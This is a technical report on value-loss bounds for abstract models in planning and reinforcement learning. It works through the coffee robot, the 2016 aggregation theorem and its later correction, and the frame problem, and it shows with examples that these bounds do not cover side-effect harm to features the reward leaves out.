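# Value-Loss Bounds for Abstract Models and the Harm They Do Not Cover

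## What a value-loss bound promises

In automated planning, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behavior by trial and reward, the agent usually works from a model much simpler than the world it acts in. A value-loss bound is a theorem that limits how much performance the agent can lose through this simplification. Performance here means the total expected reward, as the designer defined it. An action that harms someone without lowering that total does not violate the bound, so whether the bound limits a particular harm depends on the reward the designer wrote and on what the theorem compares.

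### Decision processes and value

Most of the theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of choice over time. As Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, and earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from there on,

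r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so a reward k steps away counts for only γ^k of its face value. If no single reward exceeds Rmax, no policy can be worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ).

A courier robot is at a fork in a corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The ramp on the left leads to the delivery desk in two moves, and the level passage on the right leads there in three. Delivery gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and there are no other rewards. The reward is discounted once if the robot takes the ramp, which makes it worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the fork. It is discounted twice if the robot takes the passage, which makes it worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the optimal policy takes the ramp.

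### Why planners shrink models

Designers usually describe a state by its features, such as the robot's position or whether a door is open, rather than listing states one by one. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so n such features give 2^n states, which is about a million for twenty features and about a trillion for forty. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that planners have algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. Such algorithms help little when the number of states is exponential in the number of features. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, mention a robot that moves objects from place to place, whose planning problem grows exponentially with the number of objects.

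State abstraction is the usual remedy. A function φ maps each state s of the detailed (ground) model to a state φ(s) of a smaller (abstract) model. Ground states with the same φ(s) form a block. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The ground model tracks the agent's position on a grid, but sideways position makes no difference to the best route, so φ can keep only the distance along the hall, giving the abstract model one state per row.

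Abel and colleagues build the abstract model by averaging over the ground states in each block. Each ground state gets a weight, and the weights in a block sum to 1. The reward for an action in a block is the weighted mean of its rewards in the block's members. The probability that an action leads from one block to another is the weighted mean of each member's total probability of landing in the target block. The planner solves this small model to obtain a policy π_A over blocks.

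The agent then acts in the large model. At each step it finds the block φ(s) that contains its full ground state s and carries out the action π_A(φ(s)). Two states in the same block always get the same action, however much they differ.

Value loss at a state s is the best value any policy can achieve from s in the ground model, minus the value that the borrowed policy π_A(φ(s)) achieves from s in the same model. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) defines the loss as the largest such gap over all states, and a value-loss bound is an upper limit on that loss. Abel's dissertation often uses a more lenient measure, the gap left by the best policy that the blocks can express. A small gap of that kind is necessary for good behavior but not sufficient, because a learner may still fail to find that policy.

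Now suppose the courier's battery is either full or low throughout the trip, and the designer subtracts 1.5 for climbing the ramp on a low battery, so that the last move up the ramp earns a reward of 8.5 instead of 10. On a low battery, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 at the fork, which is less than the 8.1 for the level passage. A planner that leaves the battery out of the model and weights the two battery levels equally computes an average reward of 9.25 for the ramp, worth 8.325 at the fork. Since this is more than 8.1, its policy always sends the robot up the ramp. That policy loses nothing when the battery is full, but loses 8.1 − 7.65 = 0.45 when it is low.

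### When two states count as the same

Abstraction methods try to shrink a problem without changing anything important about it, and they differ mainly in what they treat as important, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) puts it. Bisimulation is among the strictest of them. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a block only if, for every action a and every block B,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Pr(next state in B | s₁, a) = Pr(next state in B | s₂, a).

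In words, the two states pay the same now and have the same chances of moving into each block.

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives a procedure for applying this definition, which looks circular because it refers to the blocks it is supposed to produce. The algorithm first groups states into blocks that have the same reward for every action. It then repeatedly splits any block whose states differ in their chance of reaching some block, keeping states with equal chances together, until no such block remains. Dean and Givan proved that this yields the coarsest partition consistent with the rewards and the dynamics, and that an exact solution of the small model gives an exact solution of the large one, so the value loss is zero.

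The worked example has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and pays a reward of 1 when A is true. Grouping the eight states by reward gives two blocks, one where A is true and one where it is false. B earns no reward itself, but when A is false it changes the odds that A becomes true, so the algorithm splits the second block by whether B is true. C depends on B and on its own past, but nothing that leads to reward depends on C. The final model therefore has three states and leaves out C, and the planner loses no value by using it.

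Looser criteria merge more states. One merges states whose optimal action values agree, meaning that for each action, the value of taking it now and acting optimally afterward is the same in both. Such states may lead to different places, provided the rewards add up equally. The loosest merges states whenever the same action is best in both. Li, Walsh and Littman ranked these criteria, with two others in between, in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). As Abel recounts, they proved that every criterion except the loosest preserves an optimal policy. A shared best action is not enough because the merged states may have very different values. Averaging hides that difference, so a planner deciding whether to head for one of the states can get the comparison wrong.

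*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (2006), by the same three researchers, gives an example in which states have four features: the coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. One action raises the Color, at a cost that depends on the current Color, and another raises the Counter at a flat cost of 1. Merging states by their optimal action values keeps X, Y and Color. Merging them by the best action and its value keeps X and Y. Merging them by the best action alone keeps only X, and planning with only X gives a suboptimal policy. All three methods discard the Counter, and they would keep the same features even if the Counter recorded liters of solvent poured down a drain.

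### From exact to approximate merging

Under an exact criterion such as bisimulation, even a difference between transition probabilities of 0.70 and 0.71 prevents two states from being grouped, and in many environments no two states are exactly alike. Dean and colleagues therefore allowed a tolerance ε, so that within a block, rewards may differ by up to ε, and so may the probabilities of reaching any given block. Each transition in the small model then has a range of probabilities. Planning against the least favorable probabilities in those ranges yields a policy and a lower bound on its value in the original problem. A larger ε generally gives a smaller model and a looser guarantee. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the smallest model for a given tolerance is NP-hard, so practical methods produce a reasonably small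 one instead.

Explicit bounds on value loss came a little later in this line of work. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) credits some of them to Kim and Dean in 2003, but notes that their bounds did not show how the quality of a partition affects the loss. Abel and colleagues then bounded the loss for four kinds of approximate merging, one based on similar rewards and transitions and three on similar optimal action values or quantities derived from them.

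Other researchers replaced the yes-or-no question of whether two states match with a distance between them. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, review the original version, which Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004. The distance d between states s and s′ satisfies

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) ],

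where W is the least average distance, measured by d itself, over which one must shift probability to turn one state's next-state distribution into the other's. Differences in reward are the only raw material in this formula, and the second term merely carries later differences back to the present. Two states that differ only in a feature like C in the 1997 example lie at distance zero.

Zurek and colleagues extend such distances to problems without discounting, where the old proofs fail. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves loss bounds for agents that observe only part of their world and face infinitely many possible histories. The bounds weight errors by how often the agent visits a state, so a large error in a rarely visited state adds little. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*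 (Rosas, 2026) separates the error due to unfinished learning from the error due to the abstraction. All of these results measure error by the given reward.

### How a feature can be missing

Two features can both be absent from an abstract model and yet stand in quite different relations to its bound.

Some features affect the reward, and the planner deletes them because they affect it only a little. The courier's battery is one, and an early planning algorithm by Dearden and Boutilier relies on deletions of this sort. Here the bound does its job. With unlimited data, the bound that Jiang and colleagues prove comes to

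2/(1 − γ)² × [ ε_R + γ Rmax ε_T / (2(1 − γ)) ],

where ε_R is the abstract model's largest error about a reward and ε_T its largest total error about the chances of reaching each block. For the courier ε_T is 0, and ε_R is 0.75, the distance from the averaged payment of 9.25 to the true 10 or 8.5. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives 150. As a forecast that is useless, since the real loss is 0.45 and no policy in this problem could be worth more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. But the deletion does register, and if the designer halved the charge for a low battery, the bound would halve too.

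Other features, called unrewarded features, are in the ground model but not in the reward. Suppose the ground model records whether the tiles on the ramp are intact, and the robot cracks them on its way up. Neither the reward nor the robot's movement depends on the tiles. Deleting them from the model therefore changes neither ε_R nor ε_T, and adds zero to both the bound and the true value loss. Sharper mathematics would not change this, because the tiles are worth no stated reward. An unrewarded feature can still belong in the abstract model if it helps predict reward, as B does in Dean and Givan's example. If cracked tiles slowed the robot down, a careful planner would keep track of them, but only because they cause late deliveries.

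Unrepresented features appear in neither the ground model nor the abstract one. For example, the ramp may run under the bedroom window of someone who works nights, and the robot's motor may wake them. Abel takes a state to describe the environment in full detail, and Dean and colleagues assume that the values of all the variables describe a state completely. Assumptions like these justify using the ground model as the standard of comparison. A value-loss theorem compares two models, so it neither bounds the effect of a feature missing from both nor shows that the effect is zero. Missing features can also affect the reward itself. If someone locks the door at the top of the ramp on Fridays and the ground model has no variable for the lock, the robot may collect far less reward than the bound would lead its owner to expect.

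This report calls both unrewarded and unrepresented features unmodeled, since in both cases the stated reward does not count the harm. For unrepresented features, a designer would have to enlarge the ground model before any theorem of this kind could apply. For unrewarded features, the model already contains the information, and the problem is the reward. Each bound holds only for the reward function used to derive it. If the designer doubles the reward for delivery, the tiles remain irrelevant and the planner can still ignore them. If the designer adds a penalty for cracking them, blocks that leave out the tiles now group states with different rewards, and the old bound does not apply to the new total reward. Anyone who wants to rely on a value-loss bound for safety therefore needs to know which objectives it covers.

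## The coffee robot: deleting features that matter little to the reward

A planning algorithm from the 1990s is simple enough that we can check this by hand. *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* (Dearden and Boutilier, 1997) describes a way to delete features from an MDP automatically and to compute, before planning starts, how much the deletions can reduce the reward. Its running example is a robot that fetches coffee.

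The robot's user sits in an office, and the coffee shop is across the street. The robot gets wet crossing the street in the rain unless it carries an umbrella, which it can pick up in the office. Six yes-or-no features describe the state: whether the robot is in the office (otherwise it is at the shop), whether it has coffee, whether it has the umbrella, whether it is wet, whether the user has coffee, and whether it is raining. This gives 2^6 = 64 states. At every step the reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

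The robot has four actions, all of which can fail. Move has two rows below because its effect on the robot's location and its effect on wetness depend on different things.

| Action | What it can change | Probability | What the odds depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | the robot's location | 0.9 | location |
| Move | whether the robot is wet | 0.9 in rain without an umbrella, otherwise 0 | rain, umbrella |
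| Buy coffee | whether the robot has coffee | 0.8 at the shop | location |
| Get umbrella | whether the robot has the umbrella | 0.9 in the office | location |
| Deliver coffee | whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee | 0.8 in the office (a further 0.1 for a spill) | location, whether the robot has coffee |

### Working backward from the reward

The algorithm starts with the features that appear in the reward, which here are the user's coffee and the robot's wetness. For each one, it computes how much the reward can still vary once that feature is fixed. The reward varies by 0.2 when the user's coffee is fixed and by 0.8 when wetness is fixed, so coffee accounts for more of the reward and the algorithm selects it first. The number of features to keep at this stage depends on the desired balance between speed and accuracy. Dearden and Boutilier keep only coffee.

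If the model contained only whether the user has coffee, the planner could not find a way to get the user any. So the algorithm finds every action that can change a kept feature and adds the features that determine the odds of that change. Delivering coffee can change whether the user has coffee, and its odds depend on the robot's location and whether the robot has coffee, so the algorithm adds both. Buying coffee and moving both depend on location, which is already included, so the algorithm stops with three features and 8 states, leaving out rain, the umbrella and wetness. The running time grows with the number of features kept and the number of action descriptions, and does not depend on the number of states.

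Small changes to the problem can undo the saving. If the designer had chosen to keep wetness, the search would have added rain and the umbrella too, restoring all 64 states. The same happens if a wet robot is slightly more likely to drop the coffee, with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2, because wetness then affects delivery. Dearden and Boutilier offer a looser version of the algorithm that ignores such small differences in probability, but they call its simplest error bound crude. In this example the bound is 41.8, although no policy can be worth more than 20.

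The basic version has exact transition probabilities and approximates only the reward. It keeps every feature that affects the probability of the kept features changing, so all the ground states in a block have the same chance of moving to each of the other blocks. In blocks where the user has coffee, the true reward is 0.8 or 1.0, and the algorithm uses the midpoint, 0.9. In the other blocks, the true reward is 0 or 0.2, and the algorithm uses 0.1.

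### The umbrella

Planning with the small model took 2 percent as long as planning with all 64 states. Under the resulting policy, the robot goes to the shop, buys coffee, comes back and delivers it. When Dearden and Boutilier compared this policy with the optimal one, it chose an optimal action in 63 of the 64 states. In the remaining state, it is raining, the user has no coffee, and the robot is in the office, dry, with neither coffee nor umbrella. The abstract policy sends the robot straight out into the rain, whereas the optimal policy has it pick up the umbrella first.

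The optimal value in that state is 15.66. The abstract policy has a value of about 12.6 there, calculated from the action descriptions in the table, so the value loss is about 3.1.

### Deriving the bound

Let Δ be the largest spread of rewards inside any block. (Dearden and Boutilier write δ for this spread and β for the discount factor.) In the coffee example, Δ is 0.2, the reward for staying dry.

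The midpoint reward is wrong by at most Δ/2 in any state. Since the small model gets the probabilities right, these errors simply add up over time, with the usual discounting. Any policy over blocks therefore has a value in the small model that differs from its true value by at most

(Δ/2)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ / (2(1 − γ)).

By a similar argument, the best values achievable in the small model and the ground model differ by at most the same amount, which is 2 in the coffee example.

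Now compare the optimal policy with the abstract one, starting both in the same state. They collect the same reward in that state, so any difference begins one step later. From then on, the small model may undervalue the optimal course by up to Δ/(2(1 − γ)) and overvalue the abstract policy by as much again. In the small model's own terms the abstract policy is at least as good as any alternative, since that is how the planner chose it. The two errors are thus the only possible source of loss, and discounting them by one step gives

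value loss ≤ γ × 2 × Δ / (2(1 − γ)) = Δγ / (1 − γ).

With Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, this is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. The more general formula of Jiang and colleagues in the previous section gives 80 for the same deletions.

Deleting the features loses the robot no reward at the first step and at most Δ at each later one. One unit at every step after the first is worth 20 − 1 = 19, so the total loss is at most 19Δ.

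### A larger test

Dearden and Boutilier also tried the method on a coffee problem with 2,048 states. A robot moves among four places and can bring its user coffee (worth 1.0 per step), a bun (0.7) and the mail (0.3). It also earns 0.1 for staying dry. Solving the full problem took 1,588 seconds. The algorithm could produce three smaller models, depending on how many of the rewarded features it kept.

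| Abstract states | Rewards left out | Δ | Bound | Largest loss | Average loss | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | bun, mail, staying dry | 1.1 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 8.26 | 0.34 s |
| 64 | mail, staying dry | 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.39 | 3.27 | 1.03 s |
| 256 | staying dry | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 9.74 s |

The bounds are close to the largest losses that occurred, so they are informative. They also show when a model is too coarse. Optimal values in this problem range from 22.4 to 42.0, and the 32-state policy can lose as much as the difference in optimal value between the best and worst starting states. The 256-state policy loses very little value, and its model still cuts planning time by more than 99 percent.

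A second test problem suited the method less well. An agent had to shape, drill, clean, paint and join two objects, and the only available abstraction kept the joining but ignored the cleaning and painting. The bound on the loss was 11.4 and the largest actual loss was 10.0, while no state had a value above 20.

A designer who finds such losses unacceptable can use the small model as a starting point. When Dearden and Boutilier solved the full coffee problem starting from the 64-state solution, they reached an optimal policy in 588 seconds. They also let the robot look ahead from its current state, using the 64-state model's values to evaluate the states that each sequence of actions led to. Looking four steps ahead reduced the average loss to 0.45. Both techniques improve the policy as measured by the stated reward.

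### What the authors caution

The bound limits the absolute loss, which may still be most of the value the robot could have achieved. Dearden and Boutilier suppose the robot turns out to be unable to get coffee. The best it can do then is stay dry, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4. A robot that walks out into the rain can lose up to 3.8 of that. A planner can work out a tight bound on the relative loss only after it has computed the values.

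The authors also point out that if the algorithm deletes only features with no effect on the reward, Δ is zero and the abstract policy is optimal. Dean and Givan's feature C, deleted in the previous section, was such a feature.

After the robot has delivered the coffee, all four actions are worth exactly 18 in the small model, because none of them takes the coffee away again. The planner happened to pick Deliver coffee, which also does no damage in the full model. Dearden and Boutilier note in a footnote that this choice was arbitrary, and they put the word "harmless" in quotation marks. If the planner had picked Move, the robot would have kept crossing the street and got wet whenever it was raining and it had no umbrella.

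A dry robot that stays in after delivering the coffee has a value of 20. If it keeps crossing the street in the rain without an umbrella, its value is 16.22, a loss of 3.78, which is almost exactly the bound. So it was partly luck that the abstract policy agreed with the optimal one in 63 of 64 states. The bound would have held anyway, because Δ already allowed for the most that wetness could lower the reward.

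### A scuffed floor

Suppose the robot's hard wheels scuff the office floor. The designer adds a seventh feature to the ground model, recording whether the floor is scuffed, and specifies that Move always scuffs it. The robot also gets a fifth action, Glide, which changes location and wetness with the same probabilities as Move but does not scuff the floor. The reward stays the same, so scuffing is an unrewarded feature. The ground model now has 128 states.

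Neither the reward nor any action's outcome probabilities depend on the floor, so the backward search never reaches that feature and the algorithm deletes it. This leaves the same 8-state model as before. Each block now contains sixteen ground states instead of eight, but the rewards inside a block still differ by at most 0.2, so the bound of 3.8 still holds.

Without the feature, Move and Glide have identical descriptions, so they tie in every state, just as all the actions tied after the coffee had arrived. Dearden and Boutilier's planning method, policy iteration, starts from an initial policy and replaces an action only if another has a strictly higher value. Once it has settled on Move for a crossing, it will never switch to Glide. Whether the robot scuffs the floor can therefore depend on which policy the programmer happened to start with.

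Let the harm function h be c for every step on which the floor is scuffed, and 0 otherwise. If the robot's first action is Move, the floor is scuffed from the next step on, and nothing in the model repairs it. Discounted like the reward, the harm adds up to

c(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = cγ / (1 − γ) = 19c.

The harm is 3.8 if c is 0.2, 19 if c is 1 (nearly as much as the best policy can earn), and 19,000 if c is 1,000. Glide would have avoided all of this harm without giving up any reward. The value-loss bound also multiplies Δ by 19. The algorithm gets Δ from the reward function, but c is not in the problem it receives, so the theorem cannot limit c.

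Abstraction is only part of the cause. Move and Glide also tie in the full 128-state model, so a planner that solves it exactly may also choose Move, with a value loss of zero. Starting from a better policy or looking further ahead does not help either. With the full model, though, a person could simulate the policy and see the floor being scuffed, or could instruct the planner to break ties in favor of the action that changes less. Deleting the features removes both options, because the two actions are indistinguishable in the 8-state model.

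Even a good way of breaking ties would be a fragile remedy. If Glide succeeded with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, the planner would strictly prefer Move. On the way to the shop, Move's advantage would be less than 0.01 in stated value, but the planner would choose Move however large c was.

More recent planning methods merge actions in much the same way. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) deletes features irrelevant to a goal, then combines actions whose effects on the remaining features are equal. In one example, an agent moves its hand north, and if a thermostat is in the way, the movement also turns up the temperature. The goal does not depend on temperature, so the method combines the two cases into one action and lists temperature as a "side effect." It uses this list to check whether the combined action could disturb a condition the plan relies on, but leaves it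 out of the model given to the planner, which therefore has no basis for steering the hand around the thermostat.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the reduced problem still yields an optimal plan, so deleting the features makes the plan no worse for the stated goal. On one task in the video game Minecraft, their method made a leading planner more than thirty times faster. But someone responsible for the floor or the heating bill would still want to see which features were deleted.

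### Whatever the description omits stays the same

The scuffed-floor example assumed that the designer knew about the scuffing and wrote it down. But designers leave many effects out of their action descriptions, and planning languages treat whatever a description does not mention as unchanged by the action.

The convention goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained that an earlier system needed a separate statement for everything an action left unchanged, such as that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. They decided "to name only those relations that are affected" and assume the rest remained valid. Dearden and Boutilier's action descriptions follow the same rule. Their four actions and six features make 24 action-feature pairs. The designer describes the six pairs in which the action can change the feature, and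 the convention fills in the other eighteen.

Some of the details it fills in affect the results. No action in the example stops the rain or dries the robot, so in the model it rains forever and a wet robot never dries. As a result, a single wet crossing can reduce the value by nearly 3.8. If the robot dried after ten steps, being wet would reduce it by only about 1.5.

Nilsson and Fikes were addressing the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action does without listing everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that with M actions and N properties, the list of non-effects runs to almost M × N statements. Boutilier and Goldszmidt (1996), in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations*, extended the analysis to actions with uncertain results. They wanted software to fill in the missing "no change" statements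 both when an action never affects a feature and when it affects the feature only under certain conditions.

Its counterpart, the ramification problem, concerns indirect effects. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of a light switch. Flipping it turns on a bulb, which lights the room so that someone can read there, but nobody would naturally list reading among the effects of flipping a switch. In Boutilier and Goldszmidt's example, moving a briefcase also moves its contents. A language with general laws, such as "the contents are wherever the briefcase is," can derive these consequences. Plain STRIPS has no such laws, so the designer must write each indirect effect into every action that causes it. If the designer forgets to do this for the briefcase, the persistence convention keeps the contents at their old location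 in the model after the briefcase moves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frame problem is more or less solved as a technical matter. But the solutions do not reveal effects that a designer has overlooked. The logician Raymond Reiter's well-known solution assumes complete information about the conditions under which each feature changes, as Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected, the general rule that most things stay the same also depends on what one counts as a thing. The rule will look safe to a designer who lists only the features that matter for coffee.

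Researchers working on harmful side effects have noticed a resemblance to the frame problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest, and suggests in a footnote that this is related to the frame problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) compares the problem of specifying all the ways in which an action does not change the environment with that of avoiding unnecessary changes to it. In both, the list of things to consider is too long to write out. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) likewise says that each action can have many effects and that penalizing every bad one is impractical.

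The resemblance has a limit. Planners avoid the long list by predicting, by default, that unmentioned features do not change, which is usually true. A reward function also gives unmentioned features a default value of zero, but only because the planner adds up the terms someone wrote. Either default can fail without the other, so correcting the reward may not be enough.

Suppose the coffee model includes the floor because the robot has another action, Mop, that cleans it, but the description of Move omits scuffing. The model predicts that the floor stays clean whenever the robot moves. After complaints, the designer subtracts 5 from the reward for every step on which the floor is scuffed, and makes sure the algorithm keeps that feature. Move and Glide still tie because neither scuffs the floor in the model, and the bound is still 3.8. In the actual office, a robot that starts on a clean floor,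 uses Move and never mops accumulates a penalty of 5 × 19 = 95.

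## The 2016 aggregation theorem, and why it does not extend to harm outside the reward

The coffee robot's bound depends on building the small model by working backward from the reward and deleting whatever the search does not reach. In 2016, Abel and colleagues proved a more general theorem that applies however the designer chose to group the states, as long as the grouped states are similar enough. Much of the later work in this section builds on that theorem.

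### The theorem and its constants

The theorem assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a measure of similarity, and merges states only if they are within ε of each other on that measure. The planner then averages over each block, solves the small model, and uses the resulting policy in the ground model. In every ground state,

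value loss ≤ 2εη,

where the factor η depends on the measure. The theorem covers four of them.

| What must agree within ε for every action | η in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Rewards, and the chance of reaching each block | (1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³ |
| Each optimal action value as a share of their sum | (m/(1 − γ) + k)/(1 − γ)² |
| The same shares, after taking exponentials | (m/(1 − γ) + εk + k)/(1 − γ)² |

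Here N is the number of ground states, m is the number of actions, and k is a constant such that the sums in two merged states differ by at most kε.

In the first row with γ = 0.9, η is 100 and the highest possible value is 10. With ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.2, or 2 percent of that maximum. The bound grows in proportion to ε and reaches 10 at ε = 0.05. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative from there on. In general, this happens once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, so the more weight a designer gives to the distant future, the more alike the merged states must be for the bound to be informative.

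Abel and colleagues tested the first measure on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the bound is vacuous for ε ≥ 0.025. In Taxi, a standard test in which the agent drives passengers to their destinations, merging states caused no loss up to about ε = 0.025. Performance then fell sharply, because the blocks no longer held the information needed to complete a trip and the agent earns nothing without completing one. In a problem with randomly generated transitions, value declined gradually because many different policies were nearly optimal. The researchers had to solve each problem in full before building the blocks, so the experiments show how far one can compress a problem, but not how much time a planner would save.

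### The proof in three steps

First, the small model's action values are close to the true ones. Let D be the largest gap between them. The small model computes an action's value in a block as the average reward plus γ times the average value of what comes next. If it used the true values for what comes next, the result would be a weighted average of the true action values of the block's members. Those all lie within ε of one another, so the error would be at most ε. In fact the small model uses its own values for what comes next. They are off by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. Hence

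D ≤ ε + γD, and so D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.01. Abel and colleagues get the same figure by imagining a process that follows the small model for some number of steps and then switches to the ground model. They add up the error from each extra step.

Second, the action that looks best in the small model is nearly the best in reality. The small model's estimate may be too low by up to ε/(1 − γ) for the truly best action and too high by as much for the action that looks best. So an agent that takes the latter action once and acts optimally afterward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.02.

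Third, the agent actually follows the small model at every step. It can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) each time, and later losses count for less, so the total is at most

(2ε/(1 − γ)) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ)².

This is the 0.2 from before. For the other three measures, Abel and colleagues argue that the optimal action values of merged states also differ by at most some larger tolerance, and then replace ε with that tolerance.

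All three steps compare sums of the stated reward. No other consequence of an action enters the argument at any point.

### A correction to one constant

The second row of the table is the most useful in practice, because a designer can compare rewards and transitions without first solving the problem. In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) report an issue in the original proof for this row and give what they believe is the first complete one.

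The trouble seems to lie in how the 2016 proof handles next states. Two merged states have nearly equal chances of moving into each block, but they may land on different members of it, and those members can differ in value. The original argument limits only the differences between blocks. Ali Taïga and colleagues instead compare the ground model with the small model directly, much as in the first step above, and obtain

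value loss ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of blocks. The corrected bound is better than the faulty one by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and it counts blocks where the 2016 paper counted ground states. For a problem the size of the coffee robot's, with 64 states in 8 blocks, and with γ = 0.9, the 2016 formula is empty from about ε = 0.00009 and the corrected one from about ε = 0.007.

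Abel agrees in the 2022 revision of his dissertation. The main theorem still has the cube of 1 − γ, though it now uses the number of blocks, but Abel acknowledges the mistake and gives the corrected bound. The constant for similar optimal action values is the same as in 2016, apart from an explicit factor for the largest reward, which is 1 here.

Some loss is unavoidable when states are only approximately alike. Ali Taïga and colleagues construct a problem with two actions and three states, two of which are merged. In one of the merged states, the first action is worth nothing and the second is worth ε/(1 − γ). Averaging the merged states makes the first action look better, so the agent chooses it and loses the full ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the loss is 0.01 and the bound is 0.38.

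### A bit that the reward does not depend on

The scuffed floor was one example of an effect that a valid bound leaves out. The general version needs only one extra bit.

Adding a bit z that starts at 0 to any MDP with states x gives ground states of the form (x, z). Suppose two of the actions, a and b, earn the same reward in every state and have the same effect on x, but b also sets z permanently to 1. No other action changes z, and neither the reward nor the way x changes depends on z. The designer drops z, so (x, 0) and (x, 1) form a single block for each x.

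This abstraction is exact. The two states in each block are bisimilar, so their optimal action values are equal and ε is 0 on all four measures. The planner therefore loses no value, by the theorem.

Let the harm function h be H at every step on which z is 1, and 0 otherwise. If some optimal policy takes a or b in the starting state, then some optimal policy takes b there, because the two actions tie. Under that policy z is 1 from the next step on, so the harm adds up to Hγ/(1 − γ), as it did for the scuffed floor. At γ = 0.9 this is 9H. Replacing b with a everywhere would earn the same reward and cause no harm. The theorem holds for both policies and gives no reason to prefer either.

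A tie-breaking rule is as fragile here as it was for Move and Glide. If b earns 0.001 more than a per step, the abstraction is still exact, because b earns the extra amount whether z is 0 or 1. But b is now strictly better than a in every state, so an optimal policy never uses a. The extra reward adds up to at most 0.01 over the agent's whole future, and the harm is still 9H.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. A bisimulation for this task can keep the locations of the dishes and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper. If the robot has two ways of scrubbing, and the slightly faster one sprays the wall, the stain on the wallpaper is z.

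### What "without limit" means

For any particular harm function in these examples, the total harm is limited. If no single step causes more than H, the total cannot exceed H/(1 − γ). The theorem does not provide one limit that works for every harm function.

Even when the value loss is small, no number C computed only from the tolerance, the discount factor, the number of states and actions, and the rewards can serve as a general upper bound on harm. In the example above, any H larger than C(1 − γ)/γ makes the harm exceed C without changing any of the quantities used to compute C.

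The theorem does not extend to harm even when harm is measured on the same scale as reward. If H is 1, the discounted harm in the example is 9, which is the most any policy could cause because harm cannot begin before the second step. A designer who knows H can calculate this maximum without the theorem, and knowing that the value loss is zero does not lower it.

The argument does not show that a planner will usually cause harm. In the first version of the example, the planner may just as well pick a. Whether optimization tends to push neglected features in a bad direction depends on how those features trade off against the reward.

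### Merged states that need opposite actions

In the example with the bit z, the same action is always the harmful one. Once people know which action it is, they can penalize the planner for taking it, and the small model can represent a penalty on an action. Some abstractions make even this fix impossible.

Suppose the courier robot from the first section can reach the delivery desk by a left or a right corridor of equal length. Each morning a decorator flips a coin to choose one corridor and varnishes its floor. The robot's wheels grip wet varnish as well as a dry floor, so deliveries take equally long by both corridors. Which corridor is wet does not affect the reward or the robot's progress, so dropping that feature is again an exact abstraction with ε = 0.

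Let H be the harm from one trip through wet varnish. A policy that cannot see which corridor is wet goes left with some probability p. If the left corridor is wet, the expected harm is pH, and if the right one is wet, it is (1 − p)H. Each case is equally likely, so the average is

½pH + ½(1 − p)H = H/2.

The p cancels, so every policy over the blocks ruins the floor on half of its trips on average, whereas a robot that could see the varnish would never have to. If the decorator varnished one side more often, the robot could do better by always taking the other side, but its expected harm would still be H times the chance that that side is wet.

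After complaints, the designer subtracts H from the reward for each trip through varnish and runs the planner again. In the small model, the penalty averages to H/2 for both corridors, so they still tie and nothing improves. The old guarantee also no longer applies, because merged states now differ in reward by H. To avoid the damage, the designer has to put the varnish back into the state. The same limit applies to robots that learn penalties after deployment, if their state does not distinguish the cases that matter.

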